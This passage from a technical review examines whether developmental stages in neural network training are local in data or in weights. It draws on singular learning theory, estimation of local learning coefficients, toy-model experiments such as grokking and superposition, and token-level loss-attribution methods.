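Now suppose that the same gain of 0.01 nats applies to only a tenth of the data. The average loss falls by 0.001, and the new solution is favored from about n = 54,500. This is about thirteen times as much data, rather than ten, because log n also grows. The quantization model also predicts that networks learn rarer skills later, but because a rare skill gets a smaller share of the training signal. In singular learning theory, the delay occurs because the evidence for a more complex solution takes longer to outweigh its complexity.

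The timing alone doesn't show whether a stage is local in the data or in the weights. A gain of 0.1 nats on a tenth of the data gives the same average as a gain of 0.01 nats on all of it, so both cross at 4,170. Similarly, an LLC can rise by 5 because ten weights in one attention head that had no effect on the loss now each affect it quadratically. It can rise by the same amount if the loss for each of twenty weights across the network changes from growing like u⁴ to growing like u².

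Under the formula, if more data make the posterior move, the new solution must have a lower loss and a higher LLC, because a solution with a lower loss and a lower LLC would have had the lower free energy from the beginning. But in the small language model, the LLC falls slightly during LM3 as the loss falls, so the two main terms can't explain that stage as a Bayesian transition. Hoogland and colleagues note that the smaller terms may also play a role.

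### Losses that split into blocks

Suppose the weights fall into two groups, u and v, and the loss is a sum A(u) + B(v). Then exp(−nL) is the product of a factor that depends only on u and one that depends only on v. The integral factors the same way, so the free energies of the two groups add. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, uses this argument to prove that their learning coefficients also add.

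If the prior also splits, the posterior over u doesn't depend on v, and each block changes at its own time. Suppose the first block undergoes the transition with a gain of 0.01 nats, and the second undergoes the one with an average gain of 0.001 nats. The LLC of the whole network then rises by 5 at about 4,170 samples and by another 5 at about 54,500. Both steps are local in weights. If the later step's average gain is small because the step helps with only a tenth of the samples, that step is also local in data.

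The multitask model of Nam and colleagues has a loss of this form, since each skill has two weights of its own and no sample uses two skills. A transformer's loss doesn't have this form, because its attention heads add their outputs to a shared internal state, later heads read from that state, and the final probabilities depend on the whole state. The theory doesn't determine how close a trained transformer comes to having separate blocks, so it doesn't settle whether the transformer's stages are local.

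Separate blocks can also change at the same time, as two modes with similar singular values do. If their changes reduce the loss by the same amount and add the same complexity, the LLC of the whole network rises in a single step.

### The LLC of one component

To find out which parts of a network a stage involves, Wang and colleagues introduced refined versions of the LLC. One picks a component C, freezes all the other weights at their current values, and picks a data distribution q′. Let vol(t) be the volume of nearby settings of C's weights for which the loss on q′ is within t of its current value. The refined LLC is

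λ(w*; C, q′) = −lim log₂ [vol(t/2) / vol(t)] as t → 0,

where w* stands for the current weights. This is again the number of extra bits needed each time the tolerance halves, but now only for the weights of C. If q′ is the training distribution, the result is the weight-refined LLC of the component. If C is the whole network and q′ is some other distribution, such as computer code, the result is the data-refined LLC. One can also refine by both at once, and ask how much one attention head matters for code.

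Each component's value is measured with the rest of the network frozen, so the components' values need not add up to the value for the whole network. This can be seen in networks with only two weights, u and v, both currently zero.

| Loss | LLC of u alone | LLC of v alone | Sum | LLC of both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| (uv)² | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (u + v)² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

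With u² + v², the weights form separate blocks and the values add up.

If the loss is (uv)², freezing v at zero makes the loss zero for every value of u, so u appears to have no effect. The same is true of v when u is frozen at zero. When both can move, the loss can rise, and Lin's rule for products gives an LLC of 1/2. Real components can behave this way when each affects the loss only through the other, like the parts of an attention head that determine where it attends and what it passes on.

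The function (u + v)² depends only on the sum of the weights, so each weight can make up for a change in the other. Each slice includes this single constraint, so adding the slices counts it twice. Two heads that do the same job could produce the same overcount.

Values that add up don't prove that the blocks are separate either. The loss u² + uv + v² gives 1/2 for each weight and 1 for both together, as in the first row of the table, even though the best setting of each weight depends on the other.

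The (uv)² example also shows that a component's weight-refined LLC can change even when the component doesn't. If v stays at zero while u moves from 0 to 1, the loss remains zero throughout. But the loss as a function of v changes from 0 to v², so the weight-refined LLC of v rises from 0 to 1/2. A component's LLC curve over training therefore depends on the rest of the network.

A rise in one attention head's weight-refined LLC may mean that the head has learned something, or that another head has started to use its output, so that errors in the first head increase the loss more. For example, a previous-token head's LLC could rise when an induction head begins to use its output. Distinguishing these cases requires other evidence, such as how far the head's own weights moved.

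The values also depend on how one divides up the weights. If we describe the loss (u + v)² using the coordinates s = u + v and d = u − v, it becomes s². Then s has an LLC of 1/2 and d has an LLC of 0, which add up to the whole-network LLC of 1/2. Changing coordinates leaves the whole-network LLC the same but changes the values for the parts. A weight-refined LLC for an attention head therefore describes that particular component, and a stage confined to a single direction across many heads could show up in the LLC curves of all those heads.

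### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the LLC by disturbing the weights at random and measuring how much the loss rises:

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the disturbed weights − loss at w*).

The disturbed weights w come from a probability distribution proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²).

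Here β is usually 1/log n, and γ sets how strongly the distribution favours weights close to w*. To sample from this distribution, a program starts at the checkpoint and repeats a short step many times. Each step moves the weights down the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards w*, and adds random noise. This method is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, and each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training. For a refined LLC, the program moves only the component's weights and takes its batches from q′.

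With one weight, a loss of au², and no pull towards w*, the random motion raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ), whatever the value of a. Multiplying by nβ gives the correct answer, 1/2. With the pull, the estimate becomes

λ̂ = nβa / (2nβa + γ),

which is always too low. If nβ and γ are both 100, the estimate is 0.33 for a = 1 but only 0.01 for a = 0.01. Lowering γ to 1 gives 0.50 and 0.33. The estimate therefore depends on steepness, although the LLC itself doesn't.

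This matters particularly for data-refined LLCs. Suppose that a weight u affects only the loss on code, which is u², and a weight v affects only the loss on prose, which is v². In a mixture with 1% code, the loss is 0.01u² + 0.99v², which has an LLC of 1, the same as for an even mixture. Lin gives the general rule that two losses have the same coefficient if each is at most a constant multiple of the other. So as long as the weights are at a minimum for every kind of data, the exact data-refined LLC depends only on which patterns occur, while the estimate also depends on how often they occur, because a rare pattern contributes a shallow loss.

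Wang and colleagues predicted that induction heads would have higher values on code because repeated patterns are common there, and their estimates matched the prediction. By the argument above, part of that difference may come from the finite resolution of the estimator, or from weights that are not at a minimum for each kind of text. The measurement can still be useful for judging how much a head matters for common patterns, but it isn't quite the quantity in the definition.

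The estimator also assumes that w* is a local minimum, which a checkpoint in the middle of training probably isn't. The random steps may then find weights with a lower loss than w*, which can make the estimate negative. Hoogland and colleagues report stable estimates throughout training if γ is large enough. But a large γ also lowers the estimates in the example with one weight.

Researchers can check the estimates only where they know the true value. Lau and colleagues did this for deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights and found the estimator accurate. For most other networks, the true value is unknown, and deriving it takes mathematics specific to each model. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds for one family and notes that the bounds from an earlier method are sometimes far from the known value.

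For transformers, Wang and colleagues therefore trust only the order of the estimates, expecting a head with a higher estimate to have a higher true value. This is plausible for heads of the same size in one network, but it isn't guaranteed. For example, with nβ and γ at 100 again, a component with ten weights for which a = 1 has a true LLC of 5 and an estimate of about 3.3. A component with thirty weights for which a = 0.01 has a higher true LLC, 15, but a lower estimate, about 0.3.

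Researchers choose the settings partly by trial and error. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) picks γ from a range in which small changes don't affect the estimate. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tunes the settings until the sampling is stable, which gives γ from 1 to 5 and runs of 400 to 2,000 steps, depending on the experiment. The samplers also need testing, and *From Global to Local* (2025) proposes a benchmark for this.

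Another option is to measure the local volume at a range of tolerances instead of in the limit of zero tolerance, as *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) does. This measure can use the change in the network's outputs instead of the loss, so it also works far from a minimum and needs no artificial pull towards w*.

### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

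A training run has no posterior, and it depends on choices that the free energy formula does not include. When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger momentum all led to lower LLCs, even though the training loss fell to nearly zero in most of the runs.

Hoogland and colleagues conjectured in a 2023 post that most of what researchers call phase transitions in training are transitions in the sense of SLT. The argument is that transitions in training and in the posterior have a common cause, the shape of the loss landscape, which determines where the posterior concentrates and also steers gradient descent. But a common cause doesn't guarantee the same timing or the same sequence of solutions, because the posterior can move to a distant region regardless of what lies between, while gradient descent has to get there step by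 step.

The direct evidence comes from small models. In a toy model of superposition (a very small autoencoder), both Bayesian learning and gradient descent go through rapid transitions. The 2025 paper by Hoogland and colleagues says the general connection between the two "remains to be understood". In the interview *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland likewise told Filan that much of the work is testing whether the Bayesian predictions carry over. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, but it too calls the link to gradient descent conjectural and treats Bayesian learning as an idealised, partial model of training.

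In her review of the 2023 post, Vanessa Kosoy identifies this link as one of two missing pieces in the theory. Exact Bayesian inference is computationally intractable, so gradient descent can't be doing it. She suggests looking for a version of SLT that describes a practical algorithm, perhaps one that samples at random and approaches the posterior over time. Some property of the loss landscape might then determine how long the algorithm takes to converge, just as the learning coefficient determines how much data a solution needs.

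*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives conditions under which gradient descent on small batches behaves like a sampler from a version of the posterior. The batches must be much smaller than the dataset, the steps must be small, and the gradient noise must vary slowly as the weights change. But this result concerns the distribution that training would eventually reach, and developmental stages happen before then. *Math for AI safety* (2026) cites a broader result by Khan and Rue, who derive gradient descent and many other training methods as approximations to a single Bayesian update rule. It still describes SLT as exact only for Bayesian learning.

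Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies the path that weights take under gradient descent with random noise once the loss has reached zero. The weights can still move among solutions that fit the data equally well. For the loss (uv)², these solutions are the two axes. A process that starts at u = 1, v = 0 should drift along the u-axis to the origin and stay there. The LLC is 1/2 all along the axis, but the multiplicity is higher at the origin, so more volume is available nearby. More generally, Larsson's results suggest that the weights move towards solutions with lower LLCs and end up at the most degenerate one they can reach without leaving the set of zero loss.

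This offers a possible mechanism for the LLC to fall while the loss stays level, which is a different kind of change from the trade-off in the free energy formula. It is not yet a theory of ordinary training, because it assumes a fixed dataset, noise that is equally strong in every direction, and an analytic loss function. The last assumption rules out some common networks. Larsson identifies the likely limiting behaviour for small learning rates but doesn't prove that the process converges to it.

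Other researchers avoid the question of whether training follows the posterior. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) assigns each point on the training path its own "local Bayesian model", made up of the nearby weights and a prior centred on that point. Bayesian quantities can then describe a checkpoint without the assumption that they explain how training got there. The paper's susceptibilities measure how a component responds to a small shift in the data. According to *Structural Inference* (2025), they are closely related to the rate at which the component's refined LLC changes as the data shift, so each one relates a part of the network to a kind of data in a single number.

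Kosoy also finds no account of what makes neural network architectures special among singular models. The free energy formula applies to any model that meets its technical conditions, whether or not it has layers or attention heads. But whether a stage is local in weights depends on the architecture, which determines how nearly the loss splits into separate blocks.

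## Controlled experiments on synthetic tasks

Researchers can most easily check how close a network's loss comes to splitting into blocks when the network is small enough to inspect weight by weight. They therefore train small networks on artificial tasks, where they know in advance what there is to learn. In several cases they have also worked out how the trained network solves the task, so they can identify which weights took part in a transition and which inputs it affected.

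### Six features in two dimensions

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a network with 18 weights. The network must compress a list of six numbers, only one of which is nonzero at a time, into two numbers and then reconstruct the list. Researchers call this superposition because the six features have to share two dimensions.

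The output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W has two rows and six columns, and b contains one bias for each of the six features. Each column of W corresponds to an arrow in the plane. In the main arrangements that training passes through, arrows of equal length point to the corners of a square or a pentagon, and the network reconstructs only the features whose arrows point to a corner. For any other feature, it can output either zero or a constant 1/12, the feature's average value.

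Chen and colleagues ran gradient descent on 1,000 examples, often starting close to a square so that the run would pass through several plateaus. In one sequence, a square with one constant guess became a pentagon, which then gained a constant guess for the remaining feature. They never saw gradient descent turn a pentagon into a hexagon, although the hexagon has a lower loss. The Bayesian posterior, however, shifted from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 samples.

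Judging by the LLC, the step from pentagon to hexagon involves a single feature. The LLC rises from 7 to 8.5, and Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to three weights that the loss newly constrains (the two entries of one column and the matching bias). But the other weights change too. The arrows lengthen from 1.17 to 1.32, the biases go from −0.28 to −0.62, and the angle between neighbouring arrows shrinks from 72° to 60°. When the hexagon is rotated to line up with the pentagon, the new arrow accounts for about 70% of the squared movement in W, and the five old arrows for the rest. The old arrows' movement doesn't show up in the LLC because the loss constrains them both before and after the step.

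One can also calculate how each step affects each feature from the lengths and biases. The errors below are squared errors over all six outputs, averaged over the inputs in which the feature is active.

| Step | Where it occurs | Weights that change | Error on the feature that gains | Error on features that already had a corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square with a guess to pentagon | Gradient descent | Nearly all | about 0.3 to 0.016 | 0.007 to 0.016 |
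| Pentagon to pentagon with a guess | Gradient descent | At most three | 0.333 to 0.257 | 0.016 to 0.023 |
| Pentagon to hexagon | Posterior only | Nearly all | 0.333 to 0.048 | 0.016 to 0.048 |

Adding a constant guess is local in weights. One bias has to reach 1/12, and its column has to shrink to zero if it isn't already there. Forming a pentagon changes nearly every weight, although the main benefit goes to one feature in six. The features that already had corners get worse, because the new arrow takes up room in the same two dimensions. So even in a network this simple, a single run can contain one step that is local in weights and another that is global. A network with more room might add a feature without disturbing the others, in which case the number of weights a step changes would depend on how crowded the network is.

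The experiment also tests the free energy formula, which predicts that the posterior will move to the hexagon at about 600 samples. With only the loss and LLC terms, it would predict about 445, so the smaller terms matter at this scale. Chen and colleagues conjecture that every transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart between the same two arrangements. Their analysis supports this for all but two of the transitions they saw and is inconclusive for those two. But not every Bayesian transition has a counterpart in training, since the posterior reaches the hexagon and gradient descent apparently doesn't.

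### Modular addition and grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training examples perfectly, keeps getting new examples wrong for a long time, and then rather suddenly gets them right. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113, which is the clock-face task with 113 numbers. The transformer had four attention heads, 512 neurons and about 230,000 weights. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

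This network, too, works with waves. Its embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, gives each number a sine and a cosine at a few frequencies. The attention heads and neurons combine the waves for a and b into waves for a + b. The output weights then score each candidate answer c by adding up terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

one for each frequency k. Every term equals 1 when c is correct. With only one frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1, but different frequencies favour different wrong answers, so adding them up makes the correct one stand out. This network uses five.

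To follow the five frequencies through training, Nanda and colleagues measured the loss in two artificial conditions. They first removed everything except these frequencies from the network's output, and then removed only these frequencies and tested the network on its training pairs. The results divide training into three phases. (An epoch is one pass through the training set.)

| Phase | Epochs | What changes |
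|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Loss on the training pairs falls without any help from the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | The five frequencies gradually take over the training pairs, while loss on new pairs stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised solution disappears, and loss on new pairs suddenly drops |

The jump in test accuracy therefore comes after the network has built most of the circuit, and during the jump the network mainly removes the old solution. Nanda and colleagues attribute both circuit formation and this cleanup to weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights and so favours solutions with smaller weights. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, their networks didn't grok. Looking only at the weights that change during the jump would therefore reveal the cleanup but miss most of the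 circuit formation.

The formation of this circuit is global across the network's components. The embedding, attention heads, neurons and output weights all come to use the same frequencies, because each part must be able to process the waves that the previous part produces. The change is much more local when measured in directions. The map from neurons to outputs could use up to 113 directions, but ten of them, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, account for nearly all of it. Individual neurons are also fairly specialised. A single frequency explains most of the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons, and for 44 of those it is frequency 14. These groups of neurons resemble the groups of units in the clock-face networks that Kunin and colleagues analysed, except that here each group also depends on attention heads and an embedding that several groups share.

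As in those networks, the circuit is global in data, and removing any one of the five frequencies raises the loss considerably. The late improvement affects only the 70% of pairs outside the training set, because the network had already memorised the others. The two measurements cover the five frequencies as a group, so they can't show whether the frequencies formed together or one after another.

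The number of directions involved in the change also depends on the architecture, even when the data is the same. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which one-layer fully connected networks learned every available frequency, which would be 56 for this task, while one-layer transformers learned far fewer.

The random starting weights may also matter. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the frequencies emerge in a two-layer network by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the starting weights already favour the parts that training later strengthens. On this account, the network uses waves because of the task, but chance partly determines which weights carry which wave.

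### Sparse parity

In a sparse parity task, the input is a string of bits, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of a few of them. The network has to learn which ones. Knowing all but one of the relevant bits doesn't help predict the answer, because the remaining bit can still flip it. The loss therefore tends to stay flat for a long time and then drop suddenly.

The best-known study is *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak and colleagues, 2022). According to Nanda and colleagues, it proves that training amplifies a particular mechanism well before the loss drops, and introduces the idea of a progress measure, a quantity that improves smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour.

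The first step of training shows how progress is possible on the plateau. Consider a 41-bit string with four relevant bits, and a hidden ReLU unit with no bias whose weights have equal size but random signs. The gradient for each weight depends on how well the unit's on-off pattern correlates with the correct answer multiplied by that weight's input bit. This product reduces to the other three relevant bits if the input bit is relevant, but contains five bits if it is irrelevant. The on-off pattern correlates more strongly with the three-bit product, so in this example the gradient is about 12 times as large for the relevant weights.

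Training thus singles out the weights attached to four of the 41 inputs, about a tenth of the first layer. Every hidden unit has such weights, so the change looks local if we group the first layer's weights by input but global if we group them by hidden unit. The change is global across the data, since the same four bits determine the answer for every string.

*Multitask* sparse parity combines many sparse parity problems. Extra bits indicate which subtask applies to a string, and each subtask has its own set of relevant bits. This is the toy task behind the quantization model. Networks learn the subtasks at separate times, generally starting with the common ones. Every string belongs to exactly one subtask, so each drop in loss is local in data. The weights don't have to divide as neatly by subtask, since two subtasks may depend on the same input bit or, as in the pruning experiments, share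 hidden neurons.

### In-context linear regression

In the regression task that Hoogland and colleagues studied, the rule changes with every prompt, whereas parity and modular addition each have one fixed rule. A prompt contains up to eight examples, each with an input x of four numbers and an output y, which is a weighted sum of those numbers plus some noise. The rule is the set of coefficients in this sum, which the transformer has to infer from the examples earlier in the prompt. The transformer has two layers with four heads each, and 51,717 weights.

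| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0 to 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predictions shrink towards zero, the best guess for anyone who ignores the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | The transformer learns to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000 to 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Predictions get worse for unusually large inputs, and many weights near the output go to zero |
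| LR4 | 126,000 to 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | More weights go to zero, including some in earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000 to 500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 | The authors found no significant change |

LR1 is global in data, because the predictions shrink for prompts of every kind. LR2 is less uniform. When the transformer starts to improve at early positions in the prompt, it temporarily gets worse at later ones. By about step 23,000, it has stopped improving at later positions, but it keeps improving at early ones until training ends. The mixed hypothesis would predict this, since a single stage in the LLC curve contains changes that happen at different times on different parts of the data.

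In LR3, the transformer keeps improving on typical prompts but loses accuracy on prompts with much larger inputs than average. These prompts are so rare in training that they barely affect the average loss. Hoogland and colleagues found the deterioration only because they tested the model on inputs drawn from a wider distribution.

The clearest change in the weights is the collapse of the normalisation layers. Each layer has one weight for each of the 64 coordinates of the transformer's internal state. In the final normalisation layer, many of these weights go to zero, along with the output weights they feed into, until the prediction depends on only a few coordinates. Among the earlier normalisation layers, the collapse during LR4 is especially marked in the one just before the first attention block. The collapse happens without weight decay.

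The earlier normalisation layers start to change about halfway through LR2, before the output weights, which start to shrink towards the end of it. The change therefore doesn't simply travel backwards from the output, although the earlier layers mostly don't go as close to zero. Other parts of the network also simplify: the embeddings of tokens and positions lose dimensions, and several attention heads come to attend to fixed positions whatever the prompt contains.

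The size of the fall in the LLC doesn't show how much of the network is responsible. Over LR3 and LR4 together, the LLC drops by about 56, as if about 113 weights with an ordinary quadratic effect on the loss had stopped affecting it. The final normalisation layer and the output weights that determine the prediction total 192 weights, less than 0.4% of the network, so the whole fall could in principle come from this small component. It could also come from many small contributions in other layers, and Hoogland and colleagues don't claim to have accounted for all of it.

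Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used a version of the task in which the coefficients come from a fixed set. When the set is of moderate size, the transformer first behaves like ridge regression, a general method that works for any coefficients, and later specialises in the coefficients it has seen during training. A stage can therefore replace a working solution with a narrower one, and a researcher who examined only the final network could not tell that the general solution had existed. The change is visible in the predictions and in the LLC of the whole model, but neither shows where in the network it took place.

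### Attention heads that divide the work

Structure can also become more local during training. In one set of experiments, researchers trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads and roughly 50,000 weights to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. One head is enough for this task, since a version with only one head reached perfect accuracy after about 100 steps.

In a model with two heads, both heads at first handle much the same numbers. From about step 1,000, the LLC falls and the heads specialise, until each one copies numbers only from its own stretches of the range. The resulting structure is local in both senses, because a particular head now handles particular numbers. But the stage that produces it is global in the attention weights. It involves both heads, since one can safely stop handling a number only if the other can handle it.

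Longer lists cause the heads to divide the range into more and smaller regions. A larger set of numbers makes each region bigger but doesn't change how many there are. When the researchers added noise to the training data, the heads didn't divide the range, and the LLC didn't fall.

That fits the idea that specialisation lowers the LLC, but the LLC of the one-head model also falls somewhat, even though that model has no second head to split the range with. The researchers consider the evidence inconclusive. With three heads, two split the range and the third does roughly the opposite of the other two combined, so adding heads doesn't simply divide the range more finely.

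### Stages in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards instead of correct answers, and its behaviour determines which situations it learns from. Elliott and colleagues used a network with 15 convolutional layers to steer a mouse towards cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In some episodes the cheese was in the top left corner, and in the others it could be anywhere.

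With suitable settings, the network went through three policies. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the top left corner but took the cheese if it lay on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Across 25 runs, the LLC estimates averaged 28 for the first policy, 126 for the second and 329 for the third.

The grid is small enough to count the situations that the last change affects. There are 14,520 ways to place the mouse and the cheese. In 4,235 of them, the cheese is directly above the mouse, directly to its left, or both above and to the left, so the mouse can already reach it on a shortest path to the corner. In the other 71%, the mouse may have to behave differently. If every arrangement counts equally, the change is close to global in data. In the 25 runs, however, 40% of the training episodes were set up with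 the cheese in the corner, so the change affected at most about 42% of the starting positions used in training.

The number of stages depends on training settings such as the discount rate, which determines how much value a reward loses when it comes later. When delay reduced a reward's value very little and the cheese was often away from the corner, the network skipped the corner-seeking policy and went from random steps up and left to chasing the cheese. The same network can therefore reach the same final behaviour in either one or two stages.

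Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC only for the whole network, so we don't know which layers changed at either transition. They suggest estimating it layer by layer as a next step. This might reveal changes that don't show in the policy, because the LLC drifts downwards after the mouse has learned to go straight to the cheese, when its behaviour hardly changes.

### What the design of a task decides in advance

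The design of a synthetic task determines how its data divide into parts, so it largely settles whether improvements will be local in the data before training begins. In modular addition, every pair of numbers follows the same rule, so a network that learns the rule is bound to improve on all the pairs it hasn't memorised. In multitask parity, every string belongs to one subtask, so improvements are bound to come one subtask at a time. Text doesn't come divided into subtasks. Work on the quantization model found that most tokens seem to depend on several skills at once, and nobody has a list of the skills.

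The results about weights are more informative because the designers don't choose how the network arranges them. In the superposition model, for example, the six features interfere with one another in the weights even though they are completely separate in the data. But networks this small have few possible arrangements. A change can hardly be confined to a small part of a network with 18 weights, and two attention heads can divide a task in only a few ways.

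Nanda and colleagues also note as a limitation that a single circuit solves the whole task in their experiment, while larger models contain many circuits, often bigger ones. When a network forms only one circuit, that circuit may well involve every layer. Such experiments can't show whether a hundred circuits forming in the same network would each occupy a small part of it or would keep displacing one another, as the arrows do when a square becomes a pentagon.

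## Measurements that pair data samples with parts of the network

Without a list of the skills that text requires, researchers who decide in advance which kinds of data to test could miss a stage that helps with another kind. Several newer methods instead measure each token separately and look for tokens that behave alike. They pair each token with a direction in weight space, another token, or a component of the network.

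### Splitting the loss by token and direction

Kangaslahti and colleagues' method, POLCA (Projection-Oriented Loss Change Allocation), begins by choosing a set of directions. At regular intervals during training, they find the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply, considering only directions perpendicular to those already chosen. In their arithmetic experiment, they did this every 200 steps and chose 50 directions in a space of about 9 million dimensions. They then dropped any direction along which the average loss had risen over training as a whole, since such directions mostly reflect oscillation.

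The second step applies the gradient-times-movement sum from the first section to one token at a time, which gives each token its own loss curve along each direction. If a token's loss has a slope of 3 along a direction and the weights move by −0.1 along it, that movement lowers the loss by 0.3, whatever happens along the other directions. The running total of these changes is the token's projected loss along that direction.

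The last step is to take one direction at a time, discard the tokens whose projected loss rose overall, and cluster the remaining tokens' projected loss curves. The clustering program groups curves that lie close together and leaves out those that fit no group. A token can belong to different clusters in different directions, so the method can handle tokens that require more than one skill to predict.

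The test task was to add two three-digit numbers, where some digits of the answer need a carry from the column to their right. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position but didn't pick out the carries. In the best cluster, 51% of the tokens involved a carry, which is close to the rate for random digits (45% in the tens column and 49.5% in the hundreds column). In the best POLCA cluster, 97% of the tokens involved a carry, and the cluster held 74% of all carries, excluding those the program set aside as outliers.

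Kangaslahti and colleagues also ask whether the clusters change after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss has levelled off. They date a breakthrough to the moment when the change over the next 100 steps most exceeds the change over the previous 100. If the average date in a cluster falls after step 1,000, they count the breakthrough as hidden.

| What the clustering used | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
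|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss of each token | 51% | 0% |
| The 50 largest individual weights | 79% | 2% |
| Random directions | 90% | 3% |
| High-curvature directions, checkpoints in random order | 86% | 30% |
| High-curvature directions, checkpoints in order | 97% | 36% |

### How much the choice of directions matters

Random directions recover the carries almost as well as high-curvature directions do, but they show hardly any hidden breakthroughs.

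The first result probably occurs because all tokens share the same movement of the weights, so they differ only in the slopes of their losses. Tokens with similar gradients have similar slopes in any direction, including a random one. The carry clusters are therefore good evidence that the gradients of carries have something in common, but much weaker evidence that carrying has its own direction.

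The evidence for hidden breakthroughs depends on using high-curvature directions, and other experiments cast doubt on how much learning happens along them. The method also takes one direction every 200 steps over 10,000 steps, so about nine-tenths of them come from after step 1,000, which may bias the results toward changes late in training.

The definition of a breakthrough is also broad. It relies on the moment when a curve's slope changes the most, which even a gradually changing curve has, so the percentages measure how late the largest bend comes, not how sharp it is. If a token's projected loss drops along one direction while its ordinary loss stays flat, changes along other directions must be cancelling the drop, so such a hidden breakthrough needn't improve the model's predictions at the time.

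Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the clustering settings that worked best on the arithmetic task, so the 97% isn't an independent test. They also required each cluster to contain at least 150 of the 5,000 tokens. A skill that affects fewer than 3% of the tokens can't form its own cluster, so the method would miss the stages that are most local in data.

The second experiment used similar settings on a model with 40 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. It started with 30 directions and kept 26. The researchers labeled the clusters automatically, using the parts of speech of each token and the three tokens before it. For 22 of the 26 directions, at least one cluster had a simple label, meaning that one or two parts of speech covered 70% of its examples at some position. The researchers then refined the labels by reading the ten most typical examples. One cluster contained the words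 "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Clusters of the ordinary loss curves mainly contained tokens that continue a noun, and they showed breakthroughs only very early in training.

English has no ground truth to check the labels against, so this test is easier to pass than the arithmetic one. Labelling random groups of tokens in the same way would show how easy it is. The experiment supports the idea that tokens with similar grammar often improve together along some direction, but it doesn't show whether the improvements are confined to particular components. The paper also warns that one direction may combine several concepts.

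### When tokens pull against each other

If tokens with similar gradients share a skill, one can also look for skills by clustering the gradients. Michaud and colleagues did this with a language model's gradients on individual samples, to find the discrete skills that the quantization model assumes. Gradients at one checkpoint show which samples would currently push the weights the same way, but not when the model learned to handle them. A projected loss curve does show when, but only along a few dozen directions.

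Gradients can also point in opposite directions. For a small training step of size η along the average gradient ḡ, the loss on a token with gradient g changes by

Δℓ = −η g·ḡ,

so the token gets worse whenever its gradient points against the average. Suppose 60% of the tokens have gradient g, with length 1, and the other 40% have −g. The average gradient is then 0.2g. The loss falls by 0.2η on the majority and rises by 0.2η on the minority, and the average falls by only 0.04η. If the split were exactly even, the average loss would stop falling although every token still had a large gradient.

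Mircea and colleagues (2025) argue that the loss falls more slowly during language model training because the gradients on different tokens come to oppose one another, so that improving predictions on some tokens makes predictions on others worse. In the quantization model, by contrast, progress slows because the remaining skills are rare.

The Wikipedia experiment shows signs of such a trade-off. Kangaslahti and colleagues kept only directions along which the average loss fell, yet along a typical one they discarded about 6,700 of the 12,600 tokens because their projected loss rose. So a direction that lowers the average loss can raise the loss on more than half the tokens, at least when viewed alone. One of the remaining clusters contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France", and another contained phrases that look similar but do something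 else, such as items in a list. When the projected loss fell for one of these clusters, it rose for the other, though usually by less.

Opposed gradients make it harder to say whether a stage is local in data. A small group of tokens may get nearly all the benefit while the loss rises slightly on many others, much as the features that already had corners got slightly worse when the square became a pentagon. Such a stage is local in its benefit but could be close to global in which losses it changes. During a plateau in the average loss, large decreases on some tokens could likewise be balancing large increases on others.

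### The influence of one sample on another

Influence functions measure how the loss on sample j would change if sample i counted for slightly more in training. The usual versions measure this only for the finished model. Lee and colleagues argue that influence should change during training, and that it should change most at transitions. They use a Bayesian version, in which influence depends on the covariance of the two losses under random changes to the weights. More training on i helps with j if the two losses tend to rise and fall together, and hurts if one tends to rise when the other falls.

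When the posterior is divided between an old and a new solution, the covariance gains the extra term that the first section described. In full, this term is

π(1 − π) · Δᵢ · Δⱼ,

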